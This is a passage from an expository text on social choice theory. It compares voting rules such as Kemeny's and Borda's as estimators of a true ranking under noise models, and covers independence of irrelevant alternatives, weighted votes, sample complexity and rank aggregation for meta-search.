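With four items, the calculations can give different results. Elkind and Shah give an example with three voters, who rank the items a, b, c, d; d, a, b, c; and c, d, b, a. Items a and d each win two of their pairwise contests by two to one and lose the third by the same margin. If cyclic truths are possible, a and d are equally likely to be best. If the truth must be an order, d is more likely to be best at every p. Putting d first leaves a, b and c, and the majority preferences among them fit the order a, b, c. Putting a first leaves b, c and d, where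 the majority preferences form a cycle, so any order of them must contradict at least one majority. The difference is small. At p = 0.6, d is about 1.06 times as likely as a to be best.

The error is therefore limited, and Elkind and Shah build a model on it. They argue that a cyclic truth can make sense when quality has several dimensions, since one item may beat another on most criteria and still lose to a third. The best item can be computed quickly in their model, whereas Procaccia and colleagues show that finding it is NP-hard in the Mallows model, so no known method is fast on every large case.

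### Which voting rules are estimators

Condorcet's noise model leads to Kemeny's rule, and to Borda's in a special case. Conitzer and Sandholm start instead from a familiar voting rule and look for a noise model that makes it the maximum likelihood estimator. They require the votes to be independent and identically distributed given the correct outcome. The correct outcome can be either the best candidate or the whole ranking, and whether such a noise model exists sometimes depends on which is used.

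| Rule | How it works | Estimator of the best candidate for some noise model? | Estimator of the ranking for some noise model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional scoring rules, such as Borda's and plurality | Fixed points for each position in a vote | Yes | Yes |
| Single transferable vote | Repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those votes | No | Yes |
| Bucklin | Counts each voter's top one, then top two, and so on, until a candidate has more than half the voters | No | No |
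| Copeland | Pairwise contests won minus contests lost | No | No |
| Maximin | Ranks candidates by their worst pairwise result | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Fixes pairwise results from the strongest down, skipping any that contradict earlier ones | No | No |

For a scoring rule, suppose that when w is the best candidate, the probability of a vote is proportional to 2 raised to the number of points the vote gives w. Multiplying over all the votes gives a likelihood proportional to 2 raised to w's total score, so the most likely winner is the candidate with the highest score. For rankings, Conitzer and Sandholm use a different base for each place in the true order, with larger bases for higher places. The likelihood is then greatest when the candidates are ranked by score.

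Showing that a rule fits no noise model takes a different argument, because nobody can check every possible model. Suppose that two separate groups of votes have the same most probable outcome, s. Because the votes are independent, the probability of all the votes together is the product of the two groups' probabilities. Outcome s maximises both factors, so it also maximises the product and must be the estimate for the combined votes. A rule that gives two groups the same result but their union a different one is therefore not the maximum likelihood estimator for any noise model of this type.

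Single transferable vote fails this test for winners. In one group, three voters rank c, a, b, four rank a, b, c, and six rank b, a, c. Candidate c is eliminated first, those three votes pass to a, and a beats b by seven to six. The second group is the same with b and c exchanged, so a wins again. In the combined election b and c have nine first places each and a has eight, so a is eliminated first. The rule is still consistent for rankings. The example doesn't violate this, because the first group's full ranking is a, b, c and the second's is a, c, b. If two groups agree on the whole ranking, the candidate who comes last in both has the fewest first places in the union as well, and the same holds at each later elimination.

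Conitzer and Sandholm construct two electorates for which ranked pairs returns the ranking a, b, c, d separately but b, c, d, a when they are combined, so the shared winner drops to last place. For maximin, two electorates that each produce a, b, c, d together produce c, a, d, b.

These results depend on the votes being independent. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that without independence, every voting rule is a maximum likelihood estimator for some noise model, because the model can give zero probability to any set of votes on which the rule would return the wrong outcome. Such a model assumes that voters' errors are correlated in exactly the way that makes the rule correct, so it gives no reason to use the rule. Their negative results also don't show that the last four rules are inaccurate. A rule can come close to the best estimate on most profiles without being exactly the best estimate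 for any noise model, and they leave open how close these rules come.

### Pivato's general result

Pivato explains why scoring rules do so well in this classification. He uses "scoring rule" broadly, for any rule in which each vote gives points to each possible outcome and the outcome with the most points wins. An outcome can be a whole ranking, so Kemeny's rule is a scoring rule in which each vote gives each possible ranking one point for every pair that the vote and the ranking order the same way.

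Pivato proves that a voting rule is a maximum likelihood estimator for independent votes if and only if it is a scoring rule of this kind and meets a technical condition called balance. The likelihood of an outcome is a product of probabilities, one for each vote, so its logarithm is a sum, and each vote's term in that sum is the points it gives the outcome. Conversely, raising a constant to the power of the points gives numbers that can be scaled into probabilities. Balance ensures that the scaling factor is the same for every outcome. Without it, the rule still chooses the most probable outcome, but only for someone who thought some outcomes more likely than others before seeing any votes.

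The theorem also makes it possible to compare rules by the errors they assume. Pivato shows that Borda's rule estimates the true order if the probability of a vote falls with the sum of the squared differences between each item's true and reported positions. The table compares this error model with the Mallows model for the true order a, b, c. In both, probabilities are scaled so that a correct vote has the value 1, and the noise level is chosen so that a vote that swaps two neighbours is half as likely as a correct one.

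| Vote | Pairs wrong | Sum of squared differences in position | Relative probability, Mallows model (Kemeny) | Relative probability, squared differences (Borda) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b, a, c or a, c, b | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b, c, a or c, a, b | 2 | 6 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| c, b, a | 3 | 8 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

The Mallows and squared-difference (Borda) models differ mainly in how often a voter moves an item from one end of the order to the other. Such errors are rarer under the squared-difference model, so a vote that would require one is stronger evidence against a proposed order. For the same 60 votes in Young's second example, the most probable order is c, b, a under the Mallows model and b, c, a under the squared-difference model.

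Pivato also shows that, for a rule that accepts electorates of any size and under a mild condition, two noise models lead to the same rule only if one can be obtained from the other by raising its probabilities to a positive power and rescaling them for each vote. In the Mallows model, raising the probabilities to a power changes only φ, and so p. Preferring Kemeny's rule therefore doesn't imply any particular level of voter accuracy.

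Conitzer and Sandholm had asked whether their consistency test is sufficient as well as necessary. Pivato, drawing on a 1995 theorem by the economist Roger Myerson, answered this for rules that treat all voters alike and all outcomes alike and accept any number of voters. Such a rule is a maximum likelihood estimator exactly when it meets two conditions. The first, reinforcement, is a slightly stronger form of the consistency test that also covers ties. If two groups have some winning outcomes in common, exactly those outcomes must win when the groups vote together. The second condition is that a large enough group must prevail over a small one, except that the small group may break the large group's ties.

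Pivato warns that the existence of a noise model does not make it plausible. He thinks one should describe the errors first and then derive whatever rule follows, rather than start from a familiar rule and contrive a model to justify it. He also calls independence highly unrealistic, because voters share sources of information and talk to one another. *Objective Social Choice* (Pitis and Zhang, 2020) keeps independence but drops the assumption that all voters are equally well informed. For meta-search, Pivato's advice would mean finding out how search engines misplace pages before choosing between Borda and Kemeny. For example, an engine might occasionally put an excellent page near the bottom of its list, perhaps because it failed to read the page properly, and the Borda model treats such errors as especially rare.

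## Why independence of irrelevant alternatives loses its force when there is a true order

A true order is transitive, so if b belongs above c and c belongs above a, then b belongs above a. Votes on b against c and on c against a are therefore evidence about the order of a and b, but independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) forbids an aggregation rule from using them to rank that pair. This restriction makes an estimator of the true order discard relevant data, though it may be sensible for a rule that reconciles preferences.

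### How a third item bears on a pair

In Condorcet's 60-voter cycle, 33 voters put a above b, 42 put b above c, and 35 put c above a. Kemeny's rule returns the order b, c, a, which puts b above a against the majority on that pair. If the true order has a above b, at least one of the other two majorities must be wrong, and the narrower of them has a margin of ten votes. If the true order has b above a, only the majority for a over b has to be wrong, and its margin is six votes.

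This comparison concerns the single most probable order, and the most probable order can mislead about a narrower question, as it did about the best item in Young's other 60-voter example. The probability that b belongs above a is a sum over three orders, whose supports are 104, 94 and 80. The three orders with a above b have supports of 100, 86 and 76. With x = p/(1−p), the comparison is between

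x^104 + x^94 + x^80 and x^100 + x^86 + x^76.

Each term on the left is larger than the matching term on the right whenever x is greater than 1. So b is more likely to belong above a than below it for every p above 1/2. If all six orders were equally likely beforehand, the probability that b belongs above a is 84 percent at p = 0.6 and 55 percent at p = 0.51.

The direct evidence, the 33 to 27 vote, favours a by odds of x^6 to 1, or about 11 to 1 at p = 0.6. The indirect evidence, from the votes involving c, favours b by odds of slightly more than x^10 to 1, or about 58 to 1. Together they give odds of about 5 to 1 for b.

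A blog post, *Irrelevant alternatives aren't* (2010), gives a smaller example. One voter ranks a, b, c, another c, a, b, and two rank b, c, a. The direct votes between a and b tie at two each, but three of the four voters put b above c and three put c above a. The order b, c, a agrees with eight of the twelve pairwise votes, and no other order agrees with more than six. The post defends this order as fair because any other would make more people unhappy. Under Condorcet's noise model, it is also the best estimate of the true order, and at p = 0.6 there is a 63 percent chance that b belongs above a.

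### The same votes on a and b, with c moved

The following ballots produce Condorcet's totals. In the altered version, every voter moves c to the bottom and keeps a and b in the same order.

| Voters | Original ballot | Altered ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| 17 | b, c, a | b, a, c |
| 2 | b, a, c | b, a, c |
| 10 | c, a, b | a, b, c |
| 8 | c, b, a | b, a, c |

The altered profile has 33 ballots for a, b, c and 27 for b, a, c. Kemeny's rule returns a, b, c, with support of 153 against 147 for b, a, c. No ballot changed the order of a and b, yet the output reversed them, which violates IIA.

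An estimator of the true order should violate IIA here. In the altered profile all 60 voters put c below both a and b, so the votes on c give no evidence about which of the two ranks higher. The only remaining evidence is the 33 to 27 vote between them, which makes a the better guess at every p above 1/2. At p = 0.6, the probability that a ranks above b is 92 percent. In the original profile b is the better guess at every p above 1/2. A rule that satisfies IIA must order a and b the same way in both profiles, so it misses the more probable answer in at least one of them. Arrow's theorem implies that Kemeny's rule must violate IIA somewhere, but this is not a defect when the aim is to find a true order.

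The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion about Arrow's example of a candidate who dies after the poll, whose name he wanted officials to remove before the count. If the ballots are reports about a true order, the voters' judgements of the dead candidate c are still just as informative about a and b. Crossing c off the final ranking leaves b above a, whereas a recount without c would put a first by ignoring most of the evidence. If the voters had never considered c, a would have been the right guess on the evidence available.

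This assumes that voters judge c about as well as they judge a and b. If they knew a and b well but were guessing about c, their votes on c would be random, and the 33 to 27 majority should decide the order of a and b.

### Condorcet's objection to Borda

Condorcet believed in a true order, but he criticized Borda's rule for letting irrelevant comparisons affect the result. His example has 81 voters and three candidates, whom Young calls Peter, Paul and Jack.

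| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 30 | Peter, Paul, Jack |
| 1 | Peter, Jack, Paul |
| 29 | Paul, Peter, Jack |
| 10 | Paul, Jack, Peter |
| 10 | Jack, Peter, Paul |
| 1 | Jack, Paul, Peter |

Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, so Peter is the Condorcet winner. Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12. Borda's rule gives Paul 109 points, Peter 101 and Jack 33. Paul and Peter each have 11 last places, but Paul has 39 first places and 31 second places, while Peter has 31 first places and 39 second places. Any scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for second therefore elects Paul.

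Condorcet answered that a candidate's places do not show whom he was ranked above. Of the 39 voters who put Peter second, ten preferred him to Paul, but of the 31 who put Paul second, only one preferred him to Peter. In 1788 Condorcet wrote that Borda's method "relies on irrelevant factors to form its judgments" and was bound to lead to error. Young calls this a clear forerunner of Arrow's condition, and credits Fiona Sommerlad and Iain McLean, who translated the passage in 1989, with noticing the connection.

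Condorcet's own noise model mostly supports him in this case. The order Peter, Paul, Jack has a support of 170, and Paul, Peter, Jack has 169. Both orders put Jack last, so the votes on Jack add the same 129 to each, and the one-vote majority for Peter over Paul decides between them. At p = 0.6 the other four orders hardly matter, and Peter has a 60 percent chance of belonging above Paul. Jack still matters when p is below about 0.515, because the orders that put him higher then have enough combined probability to make Paul the better guess. As a general principle, the objection would also rule out Condorcet's solution to his 60-voter cycle, where the votes on c reverse the order of a and b.

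Borda's rule is the better estimator if voters find distant items easier to compare than close ones. Truchon (2006), in *Borda and the Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation*, assumes that each extra step between two items in the true order multiplies the odds of judging them correctly by the same factor. If voters order neighbours correctly with probability 0.6, the odds are 1.5 to 1. For items two steps apart, the odds are then 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 0.69. Truchon proves that Borda's ranking is the maximum likelihood ranking for any number of items when this pattern holds exactly.

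Each vote then counts in proportion to the distance between the two items. If the true order is Paul, Peter, Jack, Paul is two steps above Jack and Peter only one, so more voters should place Paul above Jack than place Peter above him. The ballots fit this, since 69 voters place Paul above Jack and 60 place Peter above him. These comparisons with Jack provide nearly all the useful evidence about the order of Peter and Paul. The weighted support for Paul, Peter, Jack is 40 + 60 + 2 × 69 = 238, and for Peter, Paul, Jack it is 41 + 69 + 2 × 60 = 230. The difference of eight equals the difference between the two Borda scores. With odds of 1.5 per step, the order with Paul first is 1.5^8, or about 26, times as probable as the order with Peter first.

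A much weaker condition than Truchon's exact pattern is enough to favour Paul. If voters order neighbours correctly 60 percent of the time, the order with Paul first becomes the more probable once their accuracy on items two steps apart exceeds about 61.1 percent. Condorcet's verdict therefore holds only if voters find a strong candidate and a weak one almost as hard to tell apart as two close rivals. That seems unlikely, although this case is unusually close and a larger majority for Peter would be harder to overturn.

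When only the winner matters, the noise model that Conitzer and Sandholm built for scoring rules also supports Borda's rule. The *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) present it for that rule in particular. On Condorcet's 81 ballots, it makes Paul 2^8, or 256, times as likely as Peter to be the best candidate. The model ignores the order of the other two candidates, so it leaves out the pairwise comparisons that Condorcet's objection relied on.

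### What the condition protects when rankings are preferences

If there is no true order, votes on c cannot be evidence about the correct order of a and b, and the case for IIA is stronger. Young gives two practical arguments for the condition. Without it, people can change a result by introducing irrelevant options, and an electorate cannot choose sensibly among a few options without worrying about all the others it might have considered.

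*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) illustrates the danger of vote splitting with candidates from the 2016 Republican primaries. Forty percent of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25 percent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35 percent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Sixty percent prefer Kasich to Trump, but Trump has the most first places because Rubio takes some that Kasich would otherwise have had. If Rubio's supporters moved him to the bottom, any reasonable rule would put Kasich above Trump. IIA would then require Kasich above Trump on the original ballots too.

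IIA also limits strategic voting. In Condorcet's 81-voter election, suppose that nine of the 30 voters who rank Peter, Paul, Jack dishonestly move Jack above Paul. Paul's Borda score falls to 100, and Peter wins with 101. Under IIA the move could not lift Peter above Paul, because those voters have not changed their order of the two. Blin, in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives*, considers this protection the strongest rationale for IIA and attributes it to Condorcet too, in his work on juries and elections. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, as stated in *Strategyproof Mechanisms Impossibilities*, if a rule chooses one winner from at least three options, lets any of them win and never lets a voter gain from a dishonest ballot, then one voter dictates the result.

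Kemeny's rule is open to the same tactic. In the 60-voter cycle, ten voters rank c, a, b, and Kemeny's rule puts b, their least favourite, first. If three of them insincerely move a to the top, the majority for c over a shrinks to 32 to 28, and the order a, b, c wins with support of 103 against 101. Their second choice now comes first instead of their last, although they have not changed their order of a and b.

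Even when there is a true order, voters who care about the outcome may rank strategically. A juror who wants a particular verdict, or an expert with a financial interest, may deliberately misplace c, and c's position is then evidence of the voter's tactics. The estimation argument against IIA therefore holds only if voters' errors are honest.

Some who treat rankings as preferences also reject IIA. Maskin argues that it prevents a rule from responding to how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose 45 of 100 voters rank x, z, y and 55 rank y, x, z. Borda's rule puts x ahead of y by 145 points to 110. If the 45 voters change to x, y, z, then y overtakes x with 155 points. Maskin thinks this is reasonable, since someone who puts z between x and y probably feels a larger gap between them. He shows that an outside observer with no prior information that distinguishes the options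 should expect a larger gap.

His replacement requires the output to keep its order of x and y only when each voter keeps both their order and the number of items between them. It still prevents the Rubio problem, because Rubio's supporters never put him between Kasich and Trump. Only Borda's rule satisfies it along with several mild conditions that most voting rules meet. On this view, too, third items are evidence, but of how strong the voters' preferences are.

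### Young's local independence

Young weakens IIA in a different way. He calls a set of consecutive items in the output ranking an interval. His condition, local independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the order within any interval to stay the same when voters consider only the items in it. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) gives a shorter version, in which removing the first or last item of the output must not reorder the rest. Removing items from the ends one at a time can leave any interval. Because Young's condition involves removing items, it applies to a family of rules that covers every set of items.

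Kemeny's rule satisfies local independence of irrelevant alternatives because rearranging the items inside an interval of the ranking doesn't change their order relative to anything outside it. If another arrangement of the interval had more support on its own, substituting it would raise the support of the whole ranking, which is already the maximum.

In the 60-voter cycle the output is b, c, a. Removing a leaves b above c, and removing b leaves c above a, as the majorities prefer. Removing c reverses the order of a and b, which local independence allows because c stands between them. With Peter, Paul and Jack, Kemeny's rule puts Jack last, so local independence requires the order of Peter and Paul to be the same without him.

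Young illustrates what the condition prevents with an example of 100 voters. Option a beats b by 51 to 49 and c by 54 to 46, while b beats c by 68 to 32. On these three alone, Borda's rule returns b, a, c. Political strategists then add three options, d, e and f, each of which loses to a, b and c by a majority. Borda's rule now returns c, a, b, d, e, f, reversing the first three. Kemeny's rule returns a, b, c, d, f, e, which keeps a, b and c in the order it gives them without the new options.

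Young concludes that nobody can manipulate Kemeny's rule by adding inferior options that end up at the bottom, or attractive but infeasible ones that end up at the top. Adding an option that lands in the middle can still change the winner. In the 60-voter case, a beats b by 33 to 27 when only those two are on the ballot, so a supporter of b could gain by nominating c.

### Two sets of axioms for Kemeny's rule

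Local independence also helps to single out Kemeny's rule without reference to truth or error. Young and Levenglick (1977) proved the earlier of two such results in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, where they wanted to combine the main virtues of Borda's and Condorcet's approaches. Borda's rule satisfies reinforcement, which means that when two groups separately reach the same result, they also reach it together. Condorcet's principle is that a Condorcet winner should come first.

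These properties conflict if a rule chooses only winners. Suppose a rule chooses b from the 60-voter cycle. Add 126 voters, of whom 66 rank b, a, c and 60 rank a, b, c. Among them, b is the Condorcet winner, so reinforcement requires b alone to win the combined election. But in that election a and b tie at 93 votes each and both beat c, so Condorcet's principle makes them joint winners. Young and Levenglick prove that a similar group exists whichever item the rule chooses.

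Rules that return whole rankings avoid the conflict. Kemeny's rule produces the ranking b, c, a for the original group and b, a, c for the added group. Since these rankings differ, reinforcement for rankings does not constrain the combined result.

Young and Levenglick prove that Kemeny's rule is the only rule that treats all items alike, satisfies reinforcement for rankings and meets a version of Condorcet's principle for adjacent items. Under this condition, if a majority ranks x above y, no output may put y immediately above x. If x and y tie and the rule outputs a ranking with them adjacent, it must also output the same ranking with the two swapped.

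The proof first shows that only the pairwise margins matter. If two groups of voters, G and H, have the same margins, there is a group C whose margins cancel them. When G and C are combined, every pair ties, so the rule returns every ranking, and adding G and C to H leaves H's result unchanged. By the same argument, adding H and C to G leaves G's result unchanged. Both additions produce the same electorate, so G and H have the same result. A geometric argument then shows that only three rules remain: Kemeny's, its reverse, and one that always declares every ranking tied. The condition on neighbours excludes the last two.

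Young's later characterisation replaces Young and Levenglick's condition with local independence. Kemeny's rule is the only one that treats voters alike, treats items alike, respects unanimity, and satisfies reinforcement and local independence. This follows from the 1977 theorem. With two items, a and b, each vote for a can be paired with a vote for b until one side runs out. The paired votes produce a tie and the remaining votes are unanimous, so reinforcement gives the victory to the majority. Local independence then extends majority rule to every pair of neighbours in a longer ranking, as Young and Levenglick's condition requires.

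People can therefore accept Kemeny's rule for its axioms if they see voting as a compromise, or for Condorcet's noise model if they believe in a true order. But other axioms are also reasonable for a compromise. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) keeps neutrality and reinforcement, adds continuity, and replaces the Condorcet condition with one about proportional influence when voters submit only two different rankings. The result is the mean ranking that Young rejected.

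Not every noise model leads to local independence. In *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon study voters who compare two items more accurately the further apart the items are in the true order, and find that the resulting rule violates both local independence and Condorcet's principle. Kemeny's rule satisfies local independence because Condorcet's model gives every pair the same probability of error. If search engines distinguish a very good page from a poor one more reliably than two good ones, an accurate estimate of the true order may have to violate even Young's weaker condition of local independence.

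## Weights, sample sizes and training: what a true order permits

Condorcet's model also assumes that every voter is equally accurate, but real committee members and search engines differ. If the items have a true order, past results can show which voters are right more often, and a rule can give those voters more weight. Researchers can also ask how many rankings a rule needs to find the right answer, and can train a rule on cases where the answer is already known. When voters simply want different things, there is no correct order against which to measure voters or rules.

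### Unequal votes

Suppose that one of two options, a and b, is correct, and that both were equally likely beforehand. Voter i picks the correct one with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. If a is correct, the probability of the observed votes is the product of pᵢ for everyone who chose a and 1−pᵢ for everyone who chose b. If b is correct, the factors swap. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds in favour of a:

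(product of pᵢ/(1−pᵢ) over the voters for a) ÷ (product of pᵢ/(1−pᵢ) over the voters for b).

Each voter therefore multiplies the odds in favour of their choice by pᵢ/(1−pᵢ). Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the best rule is a weighted majority vote in which voter i's vote counts for

wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)).

A voter who only guesses gets zero weight, and one who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, because that voter's choice is evidence for the other option. Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), which concerns groups whose members share an objective but may differ in ability, such as a firm's department heads. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) adds that if one option is more likely to be correct before anyone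 votes, the group should require a special majority, but the individual weights stay the same.

Young illustrates the weights with a central bank committee that votes on whether to raise interest rates. Members A and B have been right 90 percent of the time, and C, D and E 60 percent. The odds of being right are 9 to 1 for A and B and 1.5 to 1 for the others, so A and B should each have log 9 / log 1.5, or about 5.4, times as many votes as C, D or E. A and B prevail if they agree; otherwise their votes cancel and a majority of the other three decides.

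Shapley and Grofman calculate how often such a group is right. Following A alone gives 90 percent. Equal votes give only 87.7 percent, because C, D and E can outvote A and B. The weighted rule gives 92.7 percent, so the weaker members help, but only as tie-breakers.

Any ratio above 1.5 leads this committee to the same decisions as 5.4, since A and B then outweigh the other three together. If C, D and E are right 60 percent of the time, the same rule is best whenever A and B are equally accurate and right more than about 65 percent of the time. The logarithmic formula has the advantage that each voter's weight depends only on that voter's accuracy, so nobody has to recalculate the weights when members join or leave.

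One voter can outweigh all the others. Shapley and Grofman give the example of three members with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, whose odds are about 1.22, 1.5 and 2.33. The first two odds multiply to 1.83, less than 2.33, so the group should follow the third member even when both others disagree. The group is then right 70 percent of the time, against 67.3 percent under majority rule. If the weakest member's accuracy rises to 0.65, the first two odds multiply to 2.79, and majority rule becomes the best choice, with 71.9 percent accuracy. By the same arithmetic, a member who is right 90 percent of the time outweighs five colleagues who are right 60 percent of the time, but not six.

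The weights also apply to rankings. In Condorcet's model, if a candidate order agrees with voter i on sᵢ pairs, that voter contributes a factor proportional to (pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)) raised to the power sᵢ. The most probable order has the largest sum of wᵢsᵢ. Young notes that choosing this order is Kemeny's rule with weighted votes. The weights break the tie between three engines that return a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Each order agrees with its own engine on three pairs and with each of the other engines on one. The best estimate is therefore the ranking from the most accurate engine, however small its advantage.

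If one engine's weight exceeds the sum of the others, weighted Kemeny always returns that engine's ranking. This is a dictatorship in Arrow's sense, but it is also the best estimator of the true order, so whether to allow a dictator or unequal votes becomes a question of accuracy instead of fairness. Meta-search researchers have their own weighted rules, such as weighted Borda-fuse and weighted Condorcet-fuse, which give better engines more influence.

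### Unknown accuracy and shared errors

Nobody knows the true value of pᵢ, so a group has to estimate it. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) studies estimates from data, while *Towards Group Learning* (2022) considers judges who set the weights according to their own impressions of the experts. Estimates from a short record can be badly wrong. For example, an engine that was right in all ten of its test cases has an estimated accuracy of 1 and so an infinite weight, which makes it a dictator.

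Berend and Kontorovich regard independence as the only truly restrictive assumption behind the weights. Shapley and Grofman give an extreme example of what happens without it. One of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which one, and each of the others is right with probability 0.9. A voter picked at random is right 60 percent of the time, yet a unanimous vote is always wrong. Majority rule is right 81 percent of the time, while a rule that follows two-to-one majorities but reverses unanimous votes is right 82 percent of the time. The better rule violates Arrow's unanimity condition, so the case for that condition depends on how voters' errors are related as well as on how often they occur.

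Search engines are more likely to share errors than to make opposite ones, for example when two of them use the same index. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping voters with related errors into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then weighting each bloc as if it were a single voter.

### How many rankings a rule needs

Conitzer and Sandholm left open how close rules such as Copeland's and ranked pairs come to the best estimate. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) offers one measure, the number of rankings a rule needs to return the complete true order with probability at least 1−ε, whatever that order is.

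Under the Mallows model, no rule needs fewer rankings to recover the true order with a given probability than Kemeny's rule with random tie-breaking. For each profile, a rule names one order and is right only if that order is the true one. Summed over all possible true orders, the probability that the profile occurs and the rule is right is therefore at most the profile's highest likelihood under any single order. Kemeny's rule reaches this maximum for every profile, so no rule is more accurate on average. Kemeny's accuracy is also the same for every true order, so no rule has higher worst-case accuracy. Caragiannis and colleagues construct another noise model in which the maximum likelihood rule does not need the fewest rankings, so the result does not follow from Kemeny's rule being the maximum likelihood estimator alone.

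Many other rules come close. Caragiannis and colleagues call a rule pairwise-majority consistent if it returns the order that agrees with every majority whenever such an order exists. Kemeny's rule, Copeland's rule and ranked pairs all qualify. If each voter orders any given pair correctly with probability at least p, for a fixed p above 1/2, every such rule finds the true order of m items with probability at least 1−ε from a number of rankings that grows only as ln(m/ε). The chance of a wrong majority on a given pair shrinks exponentially as voters join, and there are only m(m−1)/2 pairs, so a modest number of extra voters makes an error on any of them unlikely.

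No rule can improve on this rate of growth. The proof compares the true order with the m−1 orders made by swapping one pair of neighbours in it. Each ranking changes the likelihood of the true order relative to any one of these by a factor of at most p/(1−p), so a few rankings cannot rule out all the alternatives. At p = 0.6, the proof's inequality implies that 95 percent certainty takes at least 13 rankings for ten items, 19 for a hundred and 23 for 420.

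These minimums are low for a crowd but high for a meta-search engine. Dwork and colleagues had seven engines and about 420 pages per query. Even if every engine had ranked every page, no rule could have recovered the whole order with 95 percent certainty unless p was at least 0.78.

Plurality, which ranks items by how often they come first, does much worse, because the number of rankings it needs grows exponentially with the number of items. With 20 items and p = 0.6, the item that truly belongs in nineteenth place comes first in about one ranking in 4,400, and the last item in about one in 6,600. Plurality cannot separate the two until the sample contains enough of these rare rankings. Borda's rule uses every position. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that a number of rankings proportional to m² ln(m/ε) is enough for Borda's rule, but this is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that the rule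 needs more rankings than Kemeny's.

Plurality looks better when the aim is only to find the best item. Caragiannis and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Chierichetti and Kleinberg, which suggests that plurality is not far from the best possible rule when there is one correct alternative.

### People ranking items with a known order

In *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) tested whether real voters behave as the noise models predict. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, to rank items with a known true order. In one task, workers ranked four sliding-tile puzzles by the number of moves needed to solve them. In the other, they ranked four pictures by the number of dots. The easiest puzzles were 5, 8, 11 and 14 moves from the solution, and the hardest were 11, 14, 17 and 20. The dot pictures started at 200 dots, and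 successive pictures differed by three to nine dots, depending on the difficulty. For each task, the researchers made 40 sets of items at each of four difficulty levels and collected about 20 rankings of each set, for a total of about 3,200.

They compared plurality, Borda's rule, Kemeny's rule, maximin and a statistical method based on the Thurstone model, in which each voter perceives an item's quality with normally distributed error. In simulations with four items and ten voters, Borda's rule was almost always the best of the four voting rules, and plurality was the worst at finding the top item. Kemeny's rule had a slight lead in Condorcet's model when p was above 0.6. When p was lower, Borda's rule made fewer pairwise mistakes on average, even in the full ranking. This is consistent with the result of Caragiannis and colleagues, because the rule most likely to get the whole order exactly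 right need not make the fewest pairwise mistakes on average.

The human rankings gave a different result. Borda's rule was consistently among the worst at finding the top item, and plurality never came last. For the full ranking, plurality and maximin made noticeably more mistakes than the others, as in the simulations, but there was no clear winner among Borda's rule, the Thurstone method and Kemeny's rule, which is meant for this task.

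Unequal accuracy probably explains part of the difference for the puzzles. Most workers compared them quickly in their heads, but some used pencil and paper, and a few wrote programs that found the shortest solutions. Someone with such a program deserves a far larger weight than someone who glances at the screen, but none of the five methods used weights. This explanation works less well for the dot pictures, where Mao and colleagues expected workers to be about equally good, yet the simulations still predicted the results poorly. The study had only four items per ranking, so it is weak evidence about lists of several hundred.

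When the quality of the data varies, the choice of rule may matter less than these comparisons of rules suggest. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) tested three ranking methods, including Borda's rule, on the same sets of pairwise comparisons made by language models. The methods were almost equally accurate, and their accuracy depended mostly on the quality of the pairwise comparisons.

### A guarantee without a noise model

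When the noise model is uncertain, one alternative is to assume only a limit on the rankings' average error. In *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes*, Procaccia, Shah and Zick (2015) assume that the average distance between the input rankings and the true order is at most t, measured by Kendall tau or one of several other distances. Errors may take any form within that limit, including the one that misleads the aggregation rule most.

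Every order whose average distance from the inputs is at most t could then be the true one. Their rule returns the order that minimizes the greatest distance to any of these possible orders. In one of their examples, two voters rank the items abc, and the other three rank them acb, bac and cab respectively. With t = 1.5, the possible true orders are abc, acb and bac. The rule returns abc, which differs from each of the other two on one pair.

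The output is never more than 2t from the true order. Each candidate is within t of the input rankings on average, so any two are at most 2t apart, and the rule can do at least as well as choosing one of them. Kemeny's rule has the same guarantee for Kendall tau distance, because its output is always one of the candidates.

This bound is tight for a wide range of cases. Suppose half the voters rank a, b, c, d, the other half rank b, a, c, d, and t is 1/2. Both orders are within the limit, so a rule that chooses either may be wrong about one pair, an error of 2t. Adding more voters in the same proportions doesn't help. In the Mallows model, the true order eventually becomes clear with more rankings because errors in different directions tend to cancel, but here the errors may all be in the same direction.

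The rule needs a value for t, and its guarantee weakens to 4t if the value is too low. Procaccia, Shah and Zick tested it on the puzzle and dot rankings from Mao and colleagues, giving it the true average error of each profile. It produced more accurate rankings than eleven established rules, including Kemeny's. The test favored the rule, since calculating the true average error requires the true order. The rule still did better than the others when the estimate was moderately too high, but not always when it was too low.

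### Learning from examples with known answers

A program can use past queries with known correct answers to learn how to combine rankings, without anyone choosing a noise model. *Supervised Rank Aggregation*, a 2007 conference paper by Yu-Ting Liu and colleagues, proposed this for meta-search. The training examples come from relevance judgements, in which assessors label whether, or how well, a page answers a query.

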